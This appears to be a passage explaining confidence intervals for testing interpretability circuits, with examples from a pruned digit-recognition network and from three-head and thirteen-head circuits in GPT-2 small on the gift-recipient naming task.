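For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The values of δₙ for all n add up to δ, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true average is at most 5%. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070. A more complicated version that also uses how much the scores vary cut the margin to about 0.005 in tests on GPT-2 small.

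Researchers can also oversample interventions that seem likely to fail, and they can keep the average unbiased by reducing the weight of those samples in proportion. If they sample an intervention three times as often as planned, each sample of it gets a third of the weight.

The guarantee applies only to the stated interventions, and the choice of interventions can matter more than the margin. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version in which one layer kept only half its neurons. Each test swapped some activations between two images in both networks. The two networks gave the same answer in 99.0% of tests when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

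The tests on GPT-2 used the task where the model has to name the person who receives a gift. Restoring a circuit of three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the correct behaviour, and restoring thirteen heads recovered 97.2%. The intervals overlap even with the smaller margins of error. Both estimates are precise, but they don't show whether the mechanism consists of three heads or thirteen. The three heads come late in the network, so their saved activations already include the results of earlier heads' computations. Asiaee acknowledges that the method solves the estimation problem but leaves identification open.
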